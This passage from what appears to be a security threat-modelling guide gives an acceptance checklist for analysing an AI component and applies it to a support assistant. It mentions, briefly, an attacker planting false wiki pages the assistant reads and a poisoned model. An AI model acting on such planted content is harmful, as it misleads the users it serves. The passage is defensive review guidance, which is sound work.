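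When these conditions hold, the analysis is complete as of that date. The company should reopen it when the component gains a permission or a new source of text, when somebody compromises a supplier on the map, or when attackers' costs fall sharply. Until AI's effect on those costs settles, reviewing the numbers every six months seems reasonable even if nothing else has changed.

### An acceptance checklist

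A reviewer who took no part in the analysis can use this table to decide whether to accept it.

| A finished analysis has | Sign that somebody skipped it |
|---|---|
| One named component and one specific harm | The harm is "a security breach" |
| The people who can write to each source of data | An arrow leads out of the wiki and none leads in |
| The build as well as the running system | The map has no packages, build tools or publishing credentials |
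| An entry for each way the component uses an item | The scanner appears only as a safeguard |
| The person who can switch off each protection | The map lists an approval rule but not who can change it |
| Costs with a range, and "unknown" where nobody knows | Every cost is a single number |
| The cheapest route before and after each control | The controls all protect the part the team knows best |
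| A check of what "independent" controls share | Two approvals depend on the same administrator |
| An attempt to use the cheapest route | Nobody can say who tried it, or when |
| A plan for revoking credentials and recovering | The plan names no person and lists no credentials |
| Written reasons for everything left out | The answer to "why isn't this here?" is that it seemed safe |
| A date, an owner and the events that reopen it | The component has gained permissions since the date |

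The support assistant's analysis would fail review because its 20-day estimate for the wiki route is still a guess. Nobody has tried that route since the company restricted editing. A colleague with an ordinary employee's login could find out within a week whether the editors notice a false page. The analysis also has no estimate for the model's weights, but a reviewer can accept that gap because the analyst has marked it "unknown" and the database will limit what a poisoned model can release.
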